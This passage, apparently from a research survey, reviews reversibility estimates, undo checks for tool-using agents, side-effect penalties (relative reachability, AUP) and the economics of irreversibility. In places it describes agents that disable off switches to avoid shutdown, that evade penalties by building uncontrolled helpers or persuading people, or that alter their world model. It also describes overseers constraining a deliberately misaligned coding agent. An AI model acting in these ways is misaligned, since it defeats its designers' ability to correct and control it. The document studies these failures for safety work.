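Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combine an estimate of reversibility with an operation that puts the agent back where it was. For each state and action, the agent keeps a number Φ(s, a). After taking a in s, it waits to see whether it returns to s within K steps, records y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if not, and updates

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Φ(s, a) + αy.

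With their setting of α = 0.01, Φ changes slowly. If it starts at 0.1, a hundred returns in a row raise it only to 0.67.

The agent then learns from the penalized reward

r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ(s, a)).

With λ = 0.6, a step penalty of 1 rises to 1.54 when Φ is 0.1 and stays at 1 when Φ is 1. The rest of the method is ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after each action. If an action turns out much worse than its estimate, the agent rolls back to the previous state. In the experiments, where values are mostly negative, "much worse" meant at least three times as negative as the estimate.

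The experiments consisted of 100,000 episodes in each of two small test problems. In CliffWalking, the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. In Taxi, it loses 1 point per step and 10 points for picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place, and gains 20 points for a delivery. The table shows averages per episode.

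| Agent | CliffWalking reward | Falls | Rollbacks | Taxi reward | Illegal actions | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | – | −1,652.9 | 110.2 | – |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | 3.4 | −567.1 | 0.07 | 111.5 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | 2.4 | −551.8 | 0.03 | 110.3 |
| Φ penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | – | −1,686.1 | 111.8 | – |

Rollback accounts for the whole improvement. An agent with only the penalty based on Φ does slightly worse than plain Q-learning, and an agent with both the penalty and rollback does slightly worse than one with rollback alone. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to situations in which the agent stays in place or returns to the start. Another, simpler reason is probably that an agent heading straight for its goal doesn't revisit the states along the way, so Φ falls towards zero for steps that it could easily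 have undone.

Even the improvement from rollback is smaller than it seems. In Taxi, the full method needed 111.5 rollbacks per episode, about as many as the illegal actions of plain Q-learning, so the agent apparently kept trying illegal actions about as often. Sorstkins and colleagues say that a rollback counts as a step, but their averages for steps, deliveries and illegal actions give a reward of −567.1 only if nothing is deducted for a rolled-back action. The same is true of CliffWalking. The higher reward therefore comes from cancelling the penalties for bad actions, and doesn't show that the agent learned to avoid them.

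Neither problem contains an irreversible accident. After a fall, the agent continues from the start, and an illegal drop-off leaves the taxi and its passenger where they were. The experiments therefore show the value of an undo function that the designer has to supply, and Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not have one.

### Undo for software agents

Software often has an undo function, which makes rollback more practical for agents that use a language model to edit files, run commands or make bookings. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some changes can be reversed. Going back can fail even on a computer screen, as it did for *BEAP-Agent* (2026), an agent that operates graphical interfaces. It tried to backtrack in 35.8 percent of its tasks and reached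 a valid earlier state in 65.5 percent of those attempts.

Some recent systems rely on people to specify what can be undone instead of learning it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person lists how each tool's effects can be undone and gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1. A step that restores everything can score 1, one that leaves a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. Before the agent acts, the program looks for a sequence of undo steps and gives it the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks the action if there is no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

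Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and domain. The check raised the average task score by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on airline tasks. But it helped in only 8 of the 18 combinations, and lowered the score by as much as 0.24 on shop tasks. A customer may want something that can't be undone, and an agent that refuses to do it fails at its job. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the check prevented.

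In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 tools into five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can reverse. They say an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the agent has permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted public message fails the last condition because people may remember it.

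They also tested whether undo procedures work. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the old text but erased what a colleague had written since. In the version-control program Git, the documented way to undo a commit failed to restore an unfinished merge, although their list had marked commits as exactly restorable. Classifying the tools is hard even for people with the documentation. One of the two authors, using AI suggestions, rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft list on only 75.

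To test their classes, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Their check would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it needed only nine more approvals than the simple rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of information, so they are evidence about disclosure more than about undoing changes.

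### Habits, and actions never tried

An estimate learned from experience can reflect the agent's habits rather than the environment. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a kintsugi master, broken vases come before whole ones, so h would rise when a vase is mended. The order classifier has the same problem. If it compares only neighbouring steps, it will wrongly label every move as one-way for the robot that circles clockwise through three rooms. Comparing observations up to two steps apart corrects the error in this case, because each pair of rooms then appears equally often in both orders.

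Rahaman and colleagues use random actions to keep the agent's habits out of the data, but a random agent may never reach the interesting parts of a large environment. Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on an agent whose policy keeps changing and stays somewhat random. *Leave no Trace* addresses the problem more directly, because its reset policy is trained to find a way back, though a low value can still mean only that the policy hasn't found one yet. Xie and colleagues' method is the least affected by habit because it uses human labels, which avoid the problem entirely if the person knows which states the agent can leave.

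These methods help little with a one-way action that the agent has never tried. If everything in its experience was reversible, the ideal potential is constant, the ideal order classifier outputs one half for every pair, and all the human labels are "reversible". A network trained on such data will tend to predict that the next action is reversible too. In the two mirror-image environments, no estimate could do better than chance before the first move.

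*Leave no Trace* acknowledges that its agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. The method trains 20 value networks from different initializations, since they may disagree about unfamiliar states, and can block an action if any network gives it a low value. In the grid world, this cautious rule stopped the agent from exploring when the threshold was high. In the continuous tasks, the rule made little difference. Xie and colleagues report a related failure when irreversible states first appear late in training. The classifier may label them reversible, and the agent then waits a long time before asking for help.

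An agent can also learn which actions are irreversible from mistakes made where they do no harm. In another test by Grinsztajn and colleagues, an agent had to cross a lawn without stepping on the grass, which would spoil it permanently. With the filter, the agent spoiled no grass while learning the task. But the classifier had learned from earlier recordings of a random agent, which had presumably trampled the lawn many times. Collecting such recordings is acceptable in a simulator, or with an expendable copy of the robot, if the danger looks the same there as in real use.

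Otherwise, the designer's default determines how the agent treats an action the first time. Sorstkins and colleagues got the best results in CliffWalking when Φ started at 0 to 0.1, so that the agent assumed it couldn't undo an action until it had done so. In Taxi, the best starting values were 0.8 to 0.9. They found these values by trying several in each environment, which a designer can't do where the first mistake is permanent. Waghmare and Sufi put any unrecognized tool call in the most irreversible class, so by default the agent has to ask a person before making it.

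## How do side-effect penalties use reachability?

An agent that knows its environment perfectly can still do permanent damage, because its reward may not depend on the things it damages. If a robot is rewarded for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the best policy breaks the vase. The designer can penalize broken vases and scratched floors, but nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. A side-effect penalty avoids the need for a list by reducing the agent's reward when its actions make states or goals unreachable, whatever they are.

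*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains why the agent's ability to pursue other goals is worth protecting. It describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, watch what the agent does and then correct the function. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken a machine that the corrected task requires. But the designers can start with the wrong reward function as long as the agent can still optimize the right one later.

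### From reachability to a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ^N counts as zero if it never gets there. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y, and it falls as the journey gets longer or less certain. With γ = 1, delay doesn't matter, and R is the best possible probability of ever arriving.

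At each step, the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the agent's state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight on the penalty. Because this is a penalty and not a ban, the agent can still do something irreversible if the task is worth it. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a rule that it must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid omelettes.

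The simplest measure of deviation is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. For every state x, this takes the reachability that the agent has lost by being in s and not in s′. It counts gains as zero and averages the result over all states.

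Suppose that the baseline is Home and γ = 0.99. If Pit returns the robot to Home with probability q = 0.01 per step, Home's reachability from Pit is

γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)) = 0.0099 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50.

Without the rescue, it is 0. The table shows both penalties for a robot in each of the other places, before multiplying by β.

| Robot's place | Unreachability, with rescue | Unreachability, no rescue | Relative reachability, with rescue | Relative reachability, no rescue |
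|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Ledge | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Pit | 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The rescue halves the penalty for being in Pit under either measure. Standing on Ledge incurs a penalty even before anything has gone wrong. Like the diameter, both measures depend on how slow a rescue is. If q is one in a million, Home's reachability from Pit is about 0.0001, and the penalty is almost the same as with no rescue. γ determines how much a slow rescue lowers reachability. With q = 0.01, Home's reachability from Pit is 0.08 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 1 it is 1 and the penalty disappears.

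Unreachability reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after that the agent has no reason to avoid further damage. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with relative reachability using two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states permanently out of reach, so relative reachability is 0.5 at γ = 1. Breaking both gives 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

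The relative reachability penalty also levels off, though more slowly. If there are many vases and the agent breaks k of them, the penalty is 1 − 2^(−k). The first vase adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only about twice the penalty for breaking one.

Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it detects when an agent loses access to some states, even if it gains access to others. For example, an agent that destroys one object and puts another in its place may be able to reach as many states as before, but not the same ones. Krakovna and colleagues object that this substitution would be missed if one tried to save effort by penalizing only a drop in the total number of reachable states, or in the agent's *empowerment*, a measure of how much control its actions give it over the future.

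### Which state to compare with

The obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, works badly when the environment changes on its own. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. Nobody can then restore the starting state, and relative reachability penalizes the agent even though the customer caused the change. The agent therefore takes the sushi off the belt. This is *interference*, an attempt to prevent changes that the agent does not cause.

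The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so saving it is a lasting deviation from the baseline, and the agent can incur a penalty for it at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

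Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it takes the vase off the belt, and no further penalty for leaving it off, so it gains nothing by putting it back.

The stepwise baseline also changes the penalty for a permanent loss. If the robot without a rescue falls into Pit while trying to leave Ledge, it is penalized about 0.69β for that step. Waiting in Pit then adds no penalty, because waiting is the baseline. With Home as a fixed baseline, the robot would be penalized 0.74β at every step. Like sample complexity, the stepwise comparison does not keep counting a loss after it has happened.

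### Goals instead of states

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed, protects the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The designer supplies reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

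R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it counts gains in the agent's capability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that has been switched off cannot pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown improves its prospects for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow it to hide from its designers.

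Relative reachability is nearly a special case of AUP. If each state has its own auxiliary reward, equal to 1 on first arrival there and 0 otherwise, the auxiliary values are reachabilities. The two penalties then differ only in their scaling and their treatment of gains. For the robot's step from Field to Ledge without a rescue, the average loss of reachability is 0.054. Counting gains as well raises this to 0.059, because the robot is now closer to Ledge and Pit.

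Protecting arbitrary goals helps protect the intended one only if different goals tend to become easier or harder together. Turner and colleagues argue that they often do. For example, someone who goes hiking would then take longer to reach the airport, though the two plans are unrelated. In one of their tests, protecting five random reward functions was enough to stop an agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

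*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a bound that connects AUP to reversibility. If an agent can get from s to s′ and back with certainty, in at most k steps each way, then for every reward function between 0 and 1, the optimal discounted values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a change that takes five steps to make and five to undo can alter the optimal value for any such reward function by at most 4.9, out of a maximum of 100. There is no such limit for a change the agent cannot undo.

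### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure, including a form of AUP. Besides the sushi and the vase on the belt, they used a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent can't return to the exact starting state on either path, because even when it can push the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box.

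| Baseline | Measure | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | yes | yes | no |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | no | yes | yes |
| Starting state | AUP | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | yes | only at γ = 1 | no |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | yes | only at γ = 1, ignoring gains | yes |
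| Inaction | AUP | yes | no, or only sometimes if it ignores gains | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | yes | yes | no |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | AUP | yes | yes | yes |

With the unreachability penalty and the starting state as baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone only because the penalty doesn't influence its choices. The agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum.

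These results show how well each penalty can work when its weight, β, is well chosen. Krakovna and colleagues selected β for every combination using a score that reflected what the designer really wanted. A designer who could compute that score would hardly need the penalty.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents trained with relative reachability or AUP left the switch alone when the penalty counted gains as well as losses, but disabled it when the penalty counted only losses. Krakovna and colleagues add that counting gains can discourage an agent from improving things. Counting gains also doesn't protect the switch in a similar test where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

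The full version of AUP, which uses the stepwise baseline and looks several steps ahead, passed all five of Turner and colleagues' own tests in 2019. Relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and did not count gains, disabled the off switch and put the rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the tests are stronger evidence for those design choices than for AUP's use of goals in place of states.

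### Leaving room for the next task

Relative reachability began as an intuitive formula. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a close relative of it from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent earns extra reward in state s in proportion to

Σ over i of F(i) × E[γ^(Nᵢ(s))],

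where task i is to reach goal state i, F(i) is the probability that it comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the time that the fastest policy takes to get there. The expected value is simply the reachability of goal i. If the only possible future task is to return to the start, this becomes the kind of reward for reversibility that *Leave no Trace* uses.

The formula has no baseline yet, so it leads to interference. Krakovna and colleagues define this formally using a baseline policy, which is the default behavior, such as doing nothing. An extra reward creates an *interference incentive* if, with the task reward removed, some other policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does.

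In an example with the same transitions as the One-way door, the default is to move from A to B. Staying in A keeps both future tasks possible, and it earns more than the default whenever F(A) > (1 − γ)F(B). At γ = 0.99, the agent has an interference incentive unless a task in B is at least 100 times as likely as one in A.

To remove this incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. Both agents set out for goal i, and the reward comes only when both have arrived, so its value is γ^max(N, N′), where N and N′ are the two travel times. Since max(N, N′) is never less than N′, no policy can earn more than the baseline policy does. When transitions are deterministic,

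γ^max(N, N′) = γ^N′ − max(γ^N′ − γ^N, 0).

The agent can't affect the first term, and the second is the loss that relative reachability penalizes. The two methods therefore create the same incentives.

The equivalence and the proof both fail when transitions are random. For example, suppose the robot and the reference agent are both in Pit and are rescued independently. The reward for reaching Home comes only after both have been rescued, and is worth 0.33. If the robot were already at Home, the reward would be worth 0.50. So for this goal, the robot does worse where the default would have put it than it does at Home. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent with what would have happened given the same random events, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

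In tests, the exact method with a baseline caused no interference and no side effects, while the version without a baseline always interfered with the sushi. In tasks that required irreversible actions, a reward for reversibility alone did no better than no extra reward. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes that the agent could get permanently stuck. On that puzzle, a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

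Robot planners can use the same idea without a separate penalty. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a simulated robot rearranges coloured blocks, one task at a time. A planner that considers only the current task puts a spare block on the blue region, then has to move it because the next task needs that space. A planner that also estimates the effort of future tasks puts the block elsewhere, which takes slightly more effort initially.

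### A larger environment

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who introduced the SafeLife test suite in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), thought relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. It can easily destroy fragile green patterns on the way, but this doesn't affect its reward.

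In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. The reward came from a network trained on 100,000 random steps to compress each view of the grid into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
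| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in every task but didn't eliminate them. A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects in two of the tasks without random growth, but it reduced reward. With random growth, the agent trained with this penalty usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues scored the agents on their training grids, and the results varied considerably between sets of grids. They couldn't explain why more auxiliary rewards made AUP worse in SafeLife after making it better in smaller environments.

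### How heavy a penalty

The agent ignores the penalty if its weight, λ, is too low and does nothing if λ is too high. With the scaling in the 2019 version of AUP, tasks that end when the agent reaches its goal have a sharp limit at λ = 1. The agent can't pursue auxiliary goals after the task ends, so finishing it incurs a penalty of exactly λ for a reward of 1. In SafeLife, a high enough weight also stopped the agent from moving at all.

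Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent begins to work. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reply that this assumes a range of weights at which the agent is both useful and safe. If such a range exists, it may be narrow, and the designers may miss it because the agent can foresee long-term harm that they can't.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is running. Their method is for agents that use a language model, and it replaces AUP's auxiliary values with scores from several weaker overseers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and for a cautious default action. After each step, the weight changes by

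λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that the designer accepts, and η is the size of the adjustment. At α = 0.05, one full violation raises the weight as much as 19 harmless steps lower it. The long-run average loss then stays at or below α, provided that a high enough weight makes the agent's behaviour safe.

In Overman and Bayati's tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger coding agent that was deliberately misaligned, and the rate of violations was close to the target. But a limit on the average rate gives little protection against permanent losses, because the rule reacts only after a violation and, at α = 0.05, allows an average of one violation every 20 steps. The overseers' scores also need not relate to reachability.

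### Which states, and how many

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so the penalty depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose that γ = 1 and the state records only whether a vase is intact or broken. Breaking the vase makes one of two states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Now suppose that the state also records where the pieces lie, in one of 1,000 arrangements, and that the agent can push them from any arrangement to any other. Breaking the vase then makes one of 1,001 states unreachable, and the penalty drops to about 0.001, although the damage is the same.

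Extra detail in the state can also distort relative reachability less than unreachability. If the robot's state includes the million-move odometer, unreachability reaches its maximum at the first move. Relative reachability hardly changes on a trip from Field to Home, because the trip puts less than a millionth of all states out of reach.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by importance and learning the weights from people. This makes the method less appealing, since the penalty was meant to work without knowing what people value. Naiff and Goel argue that learning what counts as a large effect may still be easier than learning values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a major event, and a cautious designer can count an effect as large if anyone thinks it is.

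They also point out that a real agent has to use its own model of the world to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it. When the agent revises that model, its measure of impact may no longer match what people mean by "impact". It could even have an incentive to change the model, if that lowers the penalty more easily than changing its behaviour.

Exact relative reachability is also hard to compute when there are many states, because it needs a value for every pair of them. That is 16 values for the robot, but about 10³⁰ for a world of fifty on-off switches. All the practical versions use a sample or an approximation. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary reward, and the future-task agents sampled ten possible goals at a time. The learned potential of Rahaman and colleagues needs only one number per state. Krakovna and colleagues also define a version for large state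 spaces that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, but the designer must specify what counts as similar.

### Delayed effects and doing nothing

A penalty measured against the stepwise baseline misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline also includes a broken vase and the penalty doesn't count the damage.

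The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent compares the rollout after its action with the one after doing nothing, and the vase breaks only in the first. Turner and colleagues show how much this matters with an off switch that the agent can disable in either of its first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 per step for staying on. In a one-step comparison, an agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it at the first changes the auxiliary value by only 1. With inaction rollouts, the comparison is with actual shutdown, and the change is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996.

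Rollouts don't fully solve the problem, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020. In their example, an agent has to open its front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for opening the door. But once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Closing it would offset the effect of opening it, and the stepwise baseline was designed to prevent offsetting.

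For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues now recommend running the baseline policy from the start, as in the older inaction baseline. They rely on the task reward to keep the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, not just once for picking it up, it loses that reward by putting the vase back. The designer must specify more about the purpose of the task, but doesn't have to specify everything else that could go wrong.

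Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define. When an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If doing nothing is the baseline, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but the designer would have to specify such a default for every kind of task.

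### Getting someone else to do it

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, in which Turner first presented AUP, describes a dilemma. An agent penalized for every change in the world has an incentive to stop other agents from changing things, but an agent that isn't penalized for what others do has an incentive to get them to do the damage.

Naiff and Goel describe a version of this problem that Stuart Armstrong raised. Relative reachability and AUP both measure what *the agent* could achieve, so an agent can avoid a penalty on gains in ability by building a helper it doesn't control. Suppose that gaining access to a locked storeroom would incur a penalty. The agent could instead build a machine that enters the storeroom and finishes the task there but ignores all further orders. The machine doesn't increase the agent's own abilities, so building it incurs little or no penalty. With the stepwise baseline,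 the agent can then stand still without penalty while the machine works.

An inaction rollout from the moment of release includes what the machine will do, and the agent incurs a penalty if that changes the agent's own prospects. But the agent could build the machine not to interfere whenever the agent pursues one of its auxiliary goals, which would leave the values in the penalty unchanged. Naiff and Goel add that the agent might not need a machine, since it could persuade a person to do the work.

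A penalty on lost reachability is harder to evade by using a helper. If the helper destroys something, the agent can no longer reach the states that contained it, just as if the agent had destroyed it. But relative reachability doesn't discourage an agent from gaining power, and Naiff and Goel warn that a powerful enough agent can make drastic changes while keeping its options open. It could remove everyone from a city and incur almost no penalty, as long as it could quickly bring them all back.

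## Why might permanent losses deserve more weight than temporary ones?

An agent that maximizes total reward already gives a lasting loss more weight than a brief one. Penalizing it for closing off options makes it even more cautious. Economists have a formal argument for such caution, based on what a decision-maker may learn by waiting. Another argument starts from the difference between an average over many agents and an average over one agent's long life.

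### The value of waiting

The economists' argument goes back to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Suppose a planner can build on a valley now or wait. Building now yields 1 immediately and 6 later. If the planner waits, they can later build and get 6, or keep the valley, which turns out to be worth 10 or 0 with equal chance.

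If the planner can't undo the building, building now is worth 7. The value of waiting depends on whether the planner learns what the valley is worth before the second choice. A planner who learns this keeps the valley when it is worth 10 and builds when it is worth 0, for an average of 8. A planner who doesn't learn it builds, because building is worth 6 and preserving the valley is worth 5 on average, so waiting is worth only 6. If the planner could undo the building without any loss and learned the valley's worth before the second choice, building now would yield 1 immediately and an average of 8 from the later choice, for a total of 9.

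| | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent building, planner learns the answer | 7 | 8 |
| Permanent building, planner learns nothing | 7 | 6 |
| Building can be undone, planner learns the answer | 9 | 8 |
| Building can be undone, planner learns nothing | 7 | 6 |

Waiting is better only if the building is permanent and the planner will learn something. The tendency to avoid irreversible choices when new information is expected is called the *irreversibility effect*.

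The planner need not be averse to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the effect from a general inequality,

E[max(build, preserve)] ≥ max(E[build], E[preserve]).

A planner who learns the values before choosing does at least as well on average as one who chooses using only their averages. In this example, the first gets 8 on average and the second gets 6. Learning can therefore raise the value of waiting, but not the value of building now, because a planner who has built has no choice left to make.

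The difference of 2 is the *quasi-option value*, the amount that learning adds for a planner who has decided to wait. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes it from the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, which is what the planner gains by being able to wait and learn instead of having to decide now or never. That option value is 1 in this example, since the best now-or-never choice would be to build, for a value of 7.

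The prospect of learning can greatly affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the valley is worth 10. Without learning, the planner should build now unless p is above 70 percent. With learning, waiting is worth 6 + 4p, so the planner should wait if p is above 25 percent. At p = 50 percent, however, a forecast of the valley's worth justifies waiting only if it is right more than 80 percent of the time.

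In the same example, the argument can also apply to a reversible loss. If undoing the building costs c, and c is at most 4, building now is worth 9 − c/2 to a planner who will learn the answer, so waiting is better once c exceeds 2. If c exceeds 4, the planner would not undo the building even after learning that the valley was worth 10, so the building is effectively permanent.

The argument also does not always favour preservation. A law protecting the valley forever would be irreversible too, and it would be worth 5 on average, less than either waiting or building now.

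The figures 7 and 8 are ordinary expected rewards, so a Bayes-optimal agent, which plans for what it might learn, already compares them and waits. Deducting the quasi-option value of 2 from building would make this agent count the benefit of learning twice. The deduction does correct the decision of a planner who uses only average values and would otherwise compare 7 with 6 and build. A penalty can also help if the designers may later correct the reward, as in Turner and colleagues' case for side-effect penalties, because the agent can't plan for a correction that its model doesn't contain.

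### When the irreversibility effect fails

In an all-or-nothing choice like the one about the valley, the prospect of free information can never make the irreversible option more attractive relative to waiting. This result does not always hold when the decision-maker chooses how much to do, such as how much of a forest to cut.

Salanié and Treich (2009) explain in *Option Value and Flexibility* that the effect always holds under two conditions. The total payoff must be the sum of a part that depends on today's choice and a part that depends on the later one, and today's choice must affect the later one only by ruling some options out. A forest that nobody can replant meets the second condition, because cutting part of it now leaves less to preserve or cut later. But if a smoothly rising cost replaces this strict limit, better information can lead to either more or less cutting now, depending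 on fine details of how the cost rises.

The effect can also reverse when today's choice directly changes how well off people are later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption over time. If scientists will soon know more, society has a reason to consume more now, because it can adjust its later consumption to the findings and will be better off on average. But it also has a reason to consume less now, because its future exposure to the risk is more uncertain when later consumption depends on what scientists find.

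For a common family of utility functions, the second reason prevails only if relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much someone dislikes risk, is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of it from 0.1 to 100. In their simulation with risk aversion of 0.5, better information reduced early consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if society couldn't remove the accumulated product faster than it decayed. With risk aversion of 2, better information sometimes increased early consumption even when the accumulation was irreversible. Irreversibility itself still favoured caution, but the other effects could outweigh it.

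Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's point that a society that has invested in pollution control can't immediately get its money back if the pollution proves harmless. The OECD notes that equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is an irreversible cost. When acting and not acting both commit resources permanently, the value of waiting isn't enough to decide between them.

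Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the effect holds much more widely than this literature suggests. They argue that several conditions presented as necessary are only sufficient, so the effect may still hold when they are not met. They accept two exceptions. One involves an oddly shaped benefit function that they consider unrealistic. In the other, a person decides how much to save before learning what return the savings will earn. Saving more keeps more options open, but someone who strongly dislikes uneven consumption may save less when expecting to learn the return. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simple condition that rules out such cases. The same paper is the source of the rule that the effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker with more flexibility.

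Part of this disagreement is about what "flexible" means. Narain and colleagues consider a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. They call a number of machines flexible if it lets the firm choose from a wide range of output levels later. The most flexible number may be high or low, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Salanié and Treich find that better information favours choices that increase the loss from later mistakes, because a well-informed decision-maker expects to make fewer mistakes. They remark that such choices seem less flexible.

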